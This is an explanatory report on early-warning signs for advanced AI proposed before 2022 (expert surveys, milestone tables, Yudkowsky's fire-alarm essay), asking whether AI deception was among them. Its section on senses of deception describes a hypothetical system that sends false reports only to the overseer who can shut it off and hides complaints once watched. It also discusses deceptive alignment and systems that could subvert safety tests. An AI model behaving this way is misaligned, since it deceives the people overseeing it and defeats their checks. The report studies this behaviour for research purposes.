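# Early-warning signs proposed for advanced AI before 2022, and whether deception was among them

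## What the lists were for, and what "deception" can mean

Early-warning signs for advanced AI are observable events proposed in advance as grounds for believing that very capable artificial intelligence is close, or that AI systems have become dangerous. Researchers, officials and commentators proposed many of them between about 2011 and 2021. Some were feats, such as a robot that can clean any house, and others were failures. Deception roughly means an AI system misleading people, but writers use the word for several different things, which makes it hard to settle whether the proposed signs included it.

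Most of the lists concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, contrasted it with "narrow" AI, which handles a single application such as translation or a board game. Expert surveys often used another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for machines that match or beat people at work tasks, though each survey defined it differently. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) quotes one definition, in which HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That definition includes cost, and arguably manual work, neither of which is part of the White House definition of AGI.

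### Why people wanted signs

Calls for warning signs grew out of an argument about timing. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, told a conference in March 2016 that "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", as Fortune (2016) reported. In an interview for Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng explained that AI that turns evil might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that Ng did not know how to work productively on something that distant. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar case when opening a series of White House conferences in 2016. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, Etzioni argued that there was ample time to deal with the longer-term worries later. The National Science and Technology Council agreed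 that AGI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy, partly because government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified.

A plan to wait is complete only if it includes a way to tell when to stop waiting. Several of those who advised waiting accepted this. The same White House report described research into milestones as particularly valuable, and recommended that a federal subcommittee monitor them and report regularly to senior officials. Barack Obama saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching, in a magazine interview quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Etzioni returned to the subject in a February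 2020 article, which the forum post *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints in full. Etzioni proposed asking what would alert people that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, was near, rather than speculating about disaster.

One reason to look for warning signs rather than forecast a date was that such forecasts had a poor record. The National Science and Technology Council cited a review of fifty years of technology forecasts in which those looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin toss. A second review covered 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had put general AI within the next 20 years. People have no cue to act if the predicted date keeps receding, but an event might give them one. Cremer and Whittlestone add that policy-makers can hardly foresee a technology's effects before its release and may be too late to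 shape them afterward. A sign is useful only if it leaves enough time for the work that people put off, and how much time is enough depends on how difficult that work is as well as how far away AGI is.

### Milestones, fire alarms, canaries and warning shots

A milestone is a capability whose date experts try to forecast, whether or not anyone means it as a warning. When White House officials asked researchers which milestones might show that AGI was approaching, they heard three kinds of answer. Some researchers pointed to success at broader and less structured tasks, and the resulting report gave the example of a housecleaning robot that could do the full range of routine chores as well as a person. Others expected a single method to replace several specialised ones. A third group named particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, which means applying what a system has learned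 on one task to a new one. All of these answers concern what a system can do, rather than how it behaves towards the people in charge of it.

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used "fire alarm" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean a signal that makes it common knowledge that action is due and socially safe. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. For example, if a library reading room smells faintly of smoke, each reader might notice but stay put because the others are still reading and leaving could look foolish. When the bell rings, they can all walk out without embarrassment.

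A canary is an early capability whose arrival signals that a larger advance is on the way. Cremer and Whittlestone take the word from the birds that miners carried underground to warn of bad air. The image is slightly misleading, since the bird collapsed because harm was already present, while many proposed AI canaries are harmless achievements. A closer parallel is a baby who pulls herself up on the furniture, because she cannot walk yet but her parents now know to fit a gate to the stairs.

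A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes many relevant people take the danger from AI more seriously. Whether an event counts therefore depends partly on how people react. Similarly, a lump of concrete that falls from a bridge and hits no one would be a warning shot if it led the city to inspect all its bridges, but not if the city did nothing. Writers have disagreed about how many people must change their minds and whether a laboratory result could ever be enough.

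A further distinction applies across these four terms, between signs of nearness, which are evidence that advanced AI is close, and signs of danger, which are evidence that AI systems act against what people want. If the housecleaning robot could clean any home as well as a person, exactly as its owner wishes, it would be a sign of nearness but not of danger. Alex Kozak of the research company X, in a comment to the White House that MIRI excerpted, gave the example of a robot that covers up messes instead of cleaning them. Even a much cruder machine that did this would be a small sign of danger, because it works against its owner's wishes, but engineers could build it without being any closer to AGI.

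This report counts a text as a list of signs if it was published before 1 January 2022 and names observable events as grounds for alarm about advanced AI. General arguments that AI is dangerous are excluded if they name nothing to look out for. Expert surveys are a borderline case because they asked when events would happen, not whether those events would be grounds for alarm. They are included because the later work on canaries built on them. Studies from after 2021 are included only where they sharpen a definition or provide something on which to test an earlier sign.

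### The Turing test

These texts often refer to a machine passing the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Turing did not say how many rounds to play, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people still dispute how to score the test. Some accounts treat the 70 per cent forecast as the pass mark, while others pass a machine that interrogators take for the human more often than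 chance would predict. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports results from a five-minute version with one human and one machine in each round. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, for the human 73 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-4o, the baseline.

### Five senses of deception

The machine in Turing's game succeeds by causing a false belief, so in one sense deception has been a sign of machine intelligence since 1950. This first sense is impersonation, in which an AI passes as a human or its work passes as a human's. Suppose a furniture shop's customer chats with "Anna" about a late sofa and never learns that Anna is software. The customer holds a false belief, but the shop's manager chose the name, and the software may have no goal that depends on the customer being fooled.

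Bluffing means misleading an opponent in a game whose rules allow it. For example, a poker program bets heavily on a pair of threes, and its opponent folds. The opponent accepted the possibility of being bluffed by playing, so a bluff is weak evidence about how the program would treat people outside the game.

In deception by people using AI, a person uses the AI as a tool to mislead others. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write letters in the style of a bank, then post them to pensioners. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, attributes the deceptive aim in such cases to the human, unless the model itself selects misleading output for its expected effect.

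The two remaining senses are the easiest to confuse. A misleading appearance is behaviour that gives a system's overseer a false belief, with no evidence that the system represents that belief. Suppose the furniture shop's software also writes a nightly report. Its developers rewarded reports that managers rated highly, and managers liked good news, so the software now writes "all complaints resolved" every night, whether or not it is true. The manager is misinformed, but the software would write the same sentence to a manager who already knew which complaints were unresolved.

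Strategic deception requires more. A system must mislead people about its actions, abilities or aims because doing so serves its goal. Suppose instead that the software gives false reports only to the one manager who can switch it off, and accurate reports to everyone else. When that manager starts reading the complaints directly, the false reports stop and complaints begin to vanish from the inbox. The software's behaviour depends on what the manager can find out. Deceptive alignment is a special case of strategic deception in which a trained model behaves as wanted during training because this helps it pursue a different goal later.

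A single false report would not be enough to tell these last two cases apart. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, which would suggest habit. Shkolnikov reaches a similar conclusion using a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades illegally and doesn't tell the user, although no part of it selects secrecy for its effect on anyone.

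Scholars define deception differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) rejects the dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", as too broad, because it would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver. In the traditional philosophical definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a statement, so someone can deceive a thief by packing a bag to make the thief think the house will be empty. For AI, Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". This definition includes failed attempts, which the traditional one excludes. The difference matters for a warning sign because an overseer is likely to observe attempts that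 failed or were soon discovered.

Other researchers leave intention out of the definition. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as any signal from an AI that leads its receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system, regardless of what happens inside it. This definition is easier to apply because an observer need not establish what the system believes or wants. But under it, the nightly report could count as deception if the manager's false confidence kept the software in use, and a warning sign defined so broadly would also pick up faults that ordinary retraining might fix.

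Whether deception was on a list therefore depends on which sense of the word is meant. A list that includes the Turing test includes impersonation, one that mentions victory at poker includes bluffing, at least in passing, and one that warns of machine-written propaganda includes deception by people using AI. All three could omit strategic deception. This is the sense most relevant to danger because, as Smith and colleagues point out, a system capable of it might also subvert the safety tests that people rely on to find other problems.

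### How to judge whether a sign is precise

A warning sign should be specific enough that someone with no stake in the argument over AI risk could tell whether it had occurred. In this report, a sign's specificity is the extent to which it settles five questions: what behaviour counts, in what system and setting, above what threshold, who decides, and what response should follow. No writer of the period used this checklist, which was made for this report, and a vague sign may still have been worth naming.

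Whether a warning sign has appeared can depend on who is judging. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed judges pairs of short written answers, one from a person and one from GPT-5. On a scale where zero means guessing, human judges scored 0.77 at picking out the machine's answer and only 0.27 at picking out the human's. GPT-5 as the judge scored about 2 on both tasks. If the sign were "judges can no longer tell the difference", it would be fairly close to being met with human judges but far from it with GPT-5.

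A household smoke detector does well on all five questions.

| Question | Household smoke detector |
|---|---|
| What behaviour? | Smoke reaches the sensor |
| In what system and setting? | The air near the ceiling of one room or landing |
| Above what threshold? | A density of smoke that the manufacturer fixes in advance |
| Decided by whom? | The circuit inside the device, with no vote by the household |
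| With what response? | Everyone goes outside and someone phones the fire service |

A family has to agree beforehand what to do when the smoke detector sounds, or the alarm is only a loud noise. Even a detector with a precise threshold can be wrong. Burnt toast can set it off, and a fire behind a closed door may burn for some minutes before it sounds. Households put up with these errors because a false alarm means only a short wait on the pavement. Without a threshold, a way to judge whether it has been reached, and an agreed response, a family has only the advice to watch out for smoke. Nobody would dispute that advice, but it doesn't specify when to leave the house.

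## Milestones named in expert surveys and interviews, 2011 to 2016

Around 2011, several groups of researchers asked specialists about the future of AI, and some of the groups asked about intermediate milestones as well as human-level AI. The questionnaires state each milestone in writing, so a reader can check whether any mention deception and how precisely they are worded.

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, published estimates they had collected at a conference on AGI in Washington in March 2009. According to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, 21 people took part. Baum and colleagues asked when AI would reach four milestones. The first was the Turing test, which a machine would pass by conversing "well enough to pass as a human". The others were matching a third-grade pupil (a child of eight or nine) at solving problems, doing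 Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, give the median answers for the first three.

| Milestone | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Third-grade performance | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

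The Turing test is the only one of the four milestones that involves deception, and only in the sense of impersonation. It would also have made a poor early-warning sign. AI Impacts reports that the participants agreed little about the order of the milestones, except that superhuman AI would not come before the others. If specialists cannot agree whether a machine will pass for human before or after it can reason like a schoolchild, they can infer little about how much work is left when a machine passes the test.

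The milestone was also loosely defined, because "well enough to pass as a human" doesn't specify how long the conversation should last or how to score it. GPT-4.5 did well in Jones and Bergen's five-minute version of the test about fifteen years before the median date for even odds, but whether it reached the milestone depends on those two choices.

### A sign five years ahead

On 16 January 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom handed out a short questionnaire at a conference on machine intelligence held by the Future of Humanity Institute, the University of Oxford research centre where they worked. They got 35 forms back, a response rate of about 41 per cent. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need social skills. In one question, they asked participants to name any milestone that,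 once reached, would lead them to expect such a machine "within five years thereafter".

Of all the questions in these surveys, this one came closest to asking for an early-warning sign, because it asked for both an event and a period of notice. Sandberg and Bostrom print 24 answers. Two people declined to name anything, and one thought the milestone had already passed. Nine answers involved an animal's mind. Some of these were as short as "Rat level intelligence", while others specified whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer). Three mentioned a child, including one that read "Toddler AGI". The rest ranged from an AI that could do AI research as well as a person to large quantum computers.

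Nobody mentioned lying or manipulation. Two people named the Turing test, one as an alternative to emulating a primate's brain and the other only in combination with logical and creative thinking. The nearest thing to manipulation was "Winning an Oxford union-style debate", which would require a machine to persuade an audience of an assigned position. But the audience knows that debaters may not believe what they argue, so this is closer to bluffing at poker than to misleading an overseer.

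The answers are weak evidence about what specialists in general thought. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the participants were self-selected and included visiting groups whose members probably shared views. They had also asked for signs that human-level AI was near, rather than for dangers. A participant very worried about deceptive machines would have had no reason to say so unless they also expected deception to arrive about five years before human-level AI.

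The same questionnaire included a much more precise milestone. Sandberg and Bostrom asked how likely IBM's computer Watson was to beat the human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* on 14 to 16 February, with the winner decided by the programme's own scoring. The median answer was 64.5 per cent, and Watson won. Even with a milestone this specific, one participant mistook a practice match for the real one and wrote in January that Watson had already won. "Toddler AGI" would leave far more room for this kind of mistake.

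Alexander Kruel put a different set of questions to specialists between 2011 and 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020). LessWrong, the community blog that published the interviews, lists 36 interviewees in its index, *interview series on risks from ai*. They include the AI researchers Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

The latest version of Kruel's questionnaire has six questions. They cover the date of AI that roughly matches people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, the importance of research on risk, and the chance of human extinction within a century. The questionnaire also lists five years as one of several periods in which an AI at about the human level might improve itself until it was vastly superhuman. Sandberg and Bostrom had instead asked about the interval before human-level AI. None of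 the questions asks for a milestone that would serve as a warning, and none mentions deception.

### The 32 tasks of the 2016 survey

A 2016 survey produced a much longer list of milestones. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The survey included questions about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, translating speech and proving new theorems. For each task, a random subset of respondents, in one case only 24 people, estimated when AI would be able to do it.

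The researchers did not simply take the middle answer. Each respondent gave three points, for example the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of success. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these points, so that F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that AI can do the task within t years, F₂(t) is the second's, and so on. They then averaged the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

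The median forecast is the number of years within which respondents, on average, give success a 50 per cent chance. If three people put the chance of success within ten years at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, so the median forecast is ten years.

The Turing test is not among the 32 tasks, and no task requires a system to lie to the people in charge of it. Six tasks touch on deception in a looser sense.

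| Task | What counts as success | Number of forecasts | Median forecast (years from 2016) | Possible sense of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song by a particular artist | Experienced listeners cannot tell it from a new song by, say, Taylor Swift | 41 | 10.8 | Impersonation |
| Reading text aloud | An expert listener cannot tell the recording from a voice actor's | 43 | 9 | Impersonation |
| High-school history essay | It would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 42 | 9.6 | Deception by people using AI |
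| Poker | Play is good enough to win the World Series of Poker | 37 | 3.6 | Bluffing |
| StarCraft 2 | The system beats the best human players at least half the time | 24 | 6 | Bluffing |
| Explaining moves in computer games | The explanation feels concise and complete to a layman | 38 | 10.2 | Misleading appearance |

The song and the voice recording are the clearest cases, since each succeeds only if a listener cannot tell that a machine made it. The essay is more doubtful, because an original essay passes a plagiarism detector honestly and deceives someone only when a pupil hands it in as their own work. Another task, making a realistic video of a room from a new angle, could help someone produce fakes, but its description doesn't require fooling viewers. The telephone banking task doesn't require deception either. The system has to serve customers as well as a human operator does without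 annoying them more, which it could do after telling them it was a machine.

Poker and StarCraft 2 both reward players for misleading an opponent, and the StarCraft description gives "hiding surprise attacks" as an example of long-term strategy. Respondents expected machines to win at both quite soon, with poker among the earliest of all 32 tasks. In the same survey, they gave even odds of human-level AI within 45 years. They evidently did not think a machine able to bluff would be close to that level, so they would have had little reason to treat a win at poker as a sign that human-level AI was near.

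The task of explaining moves is less obviously about deception, but it may be the most relevant to danger. The test is whether the explanation "feels concise and complete to a layman", and the description doesn't require it to be true. Suppose a chess program chooses a move by searching millions of positions and then prints "I wanted to protect my queen". If that satisfied a layman, the program would meet the milestone as written, even though its account of its own behaviour was false and misleading.

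Elsewhere in the survey, respondents read part of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might pose a risk, and 39 per cent thought it pointed to an important problem or one of the most important in the field. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. But Grace and colleagues did not ask what event would show that AI had become dangerous, and their list of tasks was unlikely to include one, because each task is something a person might want a machine to do. Strategic deception serves the system's own goal, often against its overseer's wishes, so it would not normally appear on such a list, and its absence tells us little about how likely the respondents thought it was.

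### How later surveys changed the list

The same group repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported on the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues added the 2022 results, from 738 respondents, in a journal version of October 2025. They kept all 32 tasks with minor edits and added seven in 2023. The new tasks were:

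- solving a long-standing mathematical problem
- wiring a house
- fine-tuning a language model
- finding and patching a security flaw
- carrying out a machine-learning study and writing it up
- replicating a published study
- building a website that takes payments

None of them involves deception in any of the senses used here, although the song task now has a short label that begins "Fake new song".

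Forecasts for the tasks that touch on deception changed little. In 2016 the median forecast for the song was early 2027, and in 2023 respondents gave it at least even odds only by 2028. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who had given years for fixed probabilities. After they trimmed the extreme answers, the average wait for even odds fell by about 2.4 years for the song, 1.9 for the voice recording and one for poker, and rose by about half a year for StarCraft 2. None of these changes was statistically significant, nor were those for the essay and the game explanations.

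The researchers kept every task whether or not they thought AI could already do it, and they fitted a gamma distribution to the answers. That curve starts at the date of the survey, so it can place a milestone very near the present but never in the past. Someone using the list as an alarm therefore can't tell whether a forecast of two or three years means that respondents were still waiting for the event or that some of them believed it had already happened.

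The 2023 survey included questions closer to deception, but not in its list of tasks. In one, respondents rated how much concern various developments deserved over the next thirty years. Of the 1,345 people who answered it, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79 per cent thought the same about AI systems manipulating public opinion on a large scale. The first concern is mostly about people using AI to deceive. The second is ambiguous, because "AI systems manipulate" could describe propagandists using AI as a tool or a system pursuing its own goals.

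Another question was whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. Sixty-one per cent of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Grace and colleagues explain that reasoning people can't interpret might lead to anything from unjust bias to "active pursuit of harm hidden by capable agents". That last possibility is strategic deception. However, the answers don't show whether respondents expected systems to conceal their reasons or to be too complicated to explain. The question is also much closer to a test of honesty than the old task about explaining moves, because it requires users to know the true reasons, not just receive an explanation that satisfies them.

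Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, dated 31 October 2025, that the group had run a fourth round of the survey in 2024 and that its results were coming soon.

### Two questions, 77 years apart

Forecasts for human-level AI varied widely with the wording of the question. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, most respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A smaller group estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning machines that could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have full automation of labor or be very close to it. Yet the pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122.

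The figure of 122 years comes from averaging everyone's curves, and people who expect a very long wait can pull that average later. The median individual answer for full automation was 100 years, which narrows the gap but still leaves it large.

The gap also appeared in later surveys. In 2022 the forecasts for even odds were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation, and in 2023 they were 2047 and 2116. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They suggest that people asked about occupations may have pictured more physical work, or may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, though the question told them to consider only feasibility. These people had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem further off. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would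 continue without major disruption. Some of the gap may therefore reflect real differences between the questions, but these seem unlikely to account for more than seventy years.

Wording also affected the answers when the event was the same. Some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of HLMI, while others gave the probability that it would arrive within a fixed period, such as ten or twenty years. In 2023 the 50 per cent point was 17 years away using the first approach and 34 years away using the second. The researchers had no evidence about which was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

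These effects make survey dates a bad trigger for action. Suppose a government had decided to start preparing for human-level AI once experts gave it even odds of arriving within 50 years. Officials who read the HLMI result in 2016 would have started at once, while officials who read the result for full automation in the same survey would have expected to wait another 72 years. Yudkowsky cited the gap between the two results in 2017 when he argued that AGI would have no fire alarm.

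The meaning of HLMI also changed between surveys, so a reported date by which experts expect it means little without the definition. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues based their definition on this one but made it stricter, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

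The individual tasks can still be useful as signs. The wording of a question in 2016 has no effect on whether listeners can tell a machine's song from Taylor Swift's. The wording effect is therefore much less of a problem for alarms based on what a machine has done than for alarms based on what experts predict.

### How precise the tasks were

Of the six tasks that touch on deception, the StarCraft 2 task is the most precise. It specifies the game, what the system can see (a video of the screen), the quality of the opponents and the share of games the system has to win. The game records the winner of each match, so a neutral judge would only need to settle which players count as the best and how many games they should play.

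The poker milestone is harder to judge, though it looks just as definite. The World Series of Poker involves a good deal of luck, so a fairly ordinary player might win a tournament, and an excellent program would probably lose most of those it entered. "Well enough to win" therefore can't mean winning once. The description gives no statistical standard, so a judge would have to choose one, such as a rate of winnings over many thousands of hands.

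The song task leaves even more open. It does not specify how many listeners would judge the songs, what score would show that they cannot tell the difference, or whether the developers may generate a thousand songs and submit the best. The description calls for "experienced" listeners, while the label in the 2023 survey calls for "expert" ones, and a devoted fan might be experienced without being an expert. The choice of judge could decide the outcome, as with the written answers that Zhao and colleagues tested.

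Any milestone on the list could also arrive without anyone seeing it. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any would choose to. This makes sense for a forecast, since respondents don't have to guess which products companies will find worth making. But if no company cares to build a StarCraft champion, the task could be feasible for years before there is a match to watch. To use a milestone as a warning sign, a judge would need either a demonstration or inside knowledge of what the laboratories could do.

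The tasks also don't indicate who should respond or how. Cremer and Whittlestone argue more broadly in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020) that forecasting studies such as those by Baum, by Müller and Bostrom and by Grace reveal little about important steps on the way to advanced AI, "let alone early-warning signs". These studies also don't explain why experts disagree or what progress would change their minds. Cremer and Whittlestone instead interviewed 25 experts about the limits of current methods.

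Their criticism of the three studies they name is fair, but Sandberg and Bostrom had at least asked for a sign with a stated amount of notice. A participant's answer of "Rat level intelligence" was usable because it implied that people would have at most about five years to prepare once a machine reached that level. On the form, Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask how to measure a machine against a rat or how people should use the five years.

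## The 2017 argument that there would be no fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event short of AGI itself would ever persuade everyone that AGI was close. He was addressing people who thought it was too early to work on making AGI safe. In his view, they were waiting for some unspecified event after which everyone would know to start. Sandberg and Bostrom's participants had named such events, but Yudkowsky thought that naming them would not help, because people would disagree about what each one meant when it happened.

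### The smoke-filled room

The argument begins with a psychology experiment. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three, and some sat with two actors who had been told to look unconcerned. Yudkowsky gives these results:

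| Who was in the room | How often anyone responded |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75 per cent of the time |
| One student with two calm actors | 10 per cent of the time |
| Three students | In 3 of 8 groups |

The result for the groups of three is more striking than it looks, because each group had three chances to produce someone who would act. If each student had acted independently, with the same 75 per cent chance as a student alone, the chance of at least one response would have been

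1 − (1 − 0.75)³ ≈ 0.98

Nearly every group should therefore have raised the alarm. Instead, five of the eight did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

Yudkowsky attributed this to pluralistic ignorance. Each student is uneasy but tries to look calm, and takes the others' calm faces as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm creates common knowledge, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He added that alarms are fairly weak evidence of fire. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire, so smoke coming from under a door should worry people more. If people still leave for the alarm and hesitate over the smoke, they must be responding to more than the alarm's value as evidence.

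He thought the same was true of AI, and suggested a way for people to check their own motives. Someone who gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a certain number of years, but feels that this is too uncertain to act on, could imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same figure and agrees on what to do at those odds. If acting would then feel much easier, the odds had little to do with their hesitation.

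### Why experts might not see it coming

Yudkowsky also argued against relying on specialists to give notice, because inventors have been badly wrong about how close they were. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one.

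Yudkowsky did not mean that "fifty years" is code for two. He meant that not seeing how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. One of the essay's readers illustrated this with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up has a chance p = 1/20 on each roll, so the expected number of rolls still to come is

1/p = 20

The expected number of remaining rolls is twenty before the first roll and still twenty after a hundred failures. A player who expects to need twenty more just before the 1 appears has made no mistake. AI research would resemble the die if people learned nothing from each advance about how many more they needed. Yudkowsky thought it nearly did, since researchers still wouldn't know after the next breakthrough how many were left. The rest of the argument depends heavily on whether he was right, because if evidence does build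 up, people can respond to it gradually and don't need an alarm.

He also argued that the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. Fermi had seen the project's results and had stopped doubting by the last three months. An outsider could still have thought nuclear energy was decades away while the reactor was running at the University of Chicago. But this argument implies that signs exist and are hidden from outsiders, so an inspector with full access to the leading laboratory might have seen the reactor coming.

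Yudkowsky next argued that researchers who judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels are judging it by tools that they will soon replace. He compared them to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933, when splitting atoms was slow and laborious, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from them as "moonshine". Yudkowsky had also asked on Twitter how long it takes before a single graduate student can do in a week anything that the whole field could once do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five years.

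Two famous surprises don't show how often experts are surprised. In MetaFilter's 2017 thread on the essay, one reader objected that AI had the opposite record, since people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes Wright and Fermi as evidence that AGI is nearer than it feels. It weakens Yudkowsky's main point less, because if experts have expected AI far too early and flight far too late, their sense of how far off a technology is can be wrong in either direction.

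### Why the smoke would always be arguable

Yudkowsky accepted that there might be signs of AGI, which he compared to smoke coming from under a door, but he denied that any of them would be beyond dispute. One reason was a selection effect. People are unsure how much intelligence each task requires, so the first impressive feats machines achieve will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

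Chess was his example. Some people once thought that a machine would have to be well on the way to general intelligence to beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997 with methods that were hard to apply to anything else. Some invented numbers show why the win was weak evidence of general progress. Suppose that beforehand an observer thought it equally likely that chess had a narrow shortcut and that it required general ability. Suppose also that a win by 1997 had a 50 per cent chance if there was a shortcut and a 5 per cent chance if there was not. After the win, the probability of a shortcut is

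(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.91

The observer has learned something about AI, but has mostly learned that chess was easier than it looked.

He was more impressed by AlphaGo, DeepMind's AI program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, because it seemed to rely on fairly general methods. He had also revised his view of how hard human learning would be to match. But he did not know whether a win at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI, and thought finding out would take something like the records of a thousand Earths. A sceptic with only one Earth's record can always reply that Go was also easier than expected.

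According to Yudkowsky, leading machine-learning scientists had already published their criteria for believing that AGI was imminent. He gave three:

- They can personally see how to build it with the tools they have.
- Their work no longer feels difficult.
- An AI impresses them with how clever it is compared with a person, in ways that still seem magical to them.

None of these would give much warning. A scientist who meets the first criterion more or less knows how to build AGI already. The second may never be met, since companies don't pay large salaries for work that has become easy. Yudkowsky described the third as an AI "seeming pretty smart in interaction and conversation", and thought that by then it would already be AGI. He named no scientists here, and the criteria look like their reasons for scepticism in reverse. Someone who writes "I don't know how to build AGI" would not necessarily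 wait until they knew how before worrying. The list is therefore better evidence of how Yudkowsky understood his opponents than of what would have changed their minds.

The third criterion is the closest the essay comes to a sign based on social behaviour. It depends entirely on the impression a system makes, and doesn't specify who must be impressed or for how long. Years later, one reader commented that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation and asked whether that made it an AGI or whether the impression was wrong, which the criterion gives no way to decide.

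The essay never mentions deception by an AI. It uses the word "cheat" only for easy ways of performing a task that people thought was hard. Only people hide anything in the essay, such as the students who conceal their unease about the smoke. Near the end, Yudkowsky mentions two research problems that have some bearing on danger. One is how to make a system that learns from rewards care about things in the world rather than the reward signal, and the other is how to make a system keep deferring to people. If either problem went unsolved, a system might have a reason to mislead its overseers, but he gives them as examples of work to start now, not as events to watch for.

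The omission is not surprising, since the essay is about signs that advanced AI is near. But the selection effect could also apply to signs of danger. The first AI systems caught giving false reports would probably be crude, and their behaviour would be fairly easy to explain as a habit picked up in training. Some people could reasonably conclude from the same report that a system was being strategically deceptive, and others that it only appeared to be.

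### A forecast about pronouns

The essay also includes a sign far more precise than any of the three criteria. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them from the audience to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, one panelist said that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. Another said that no technique would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, on which a recent result had been between 50 and 60 per cent. No one else answered.

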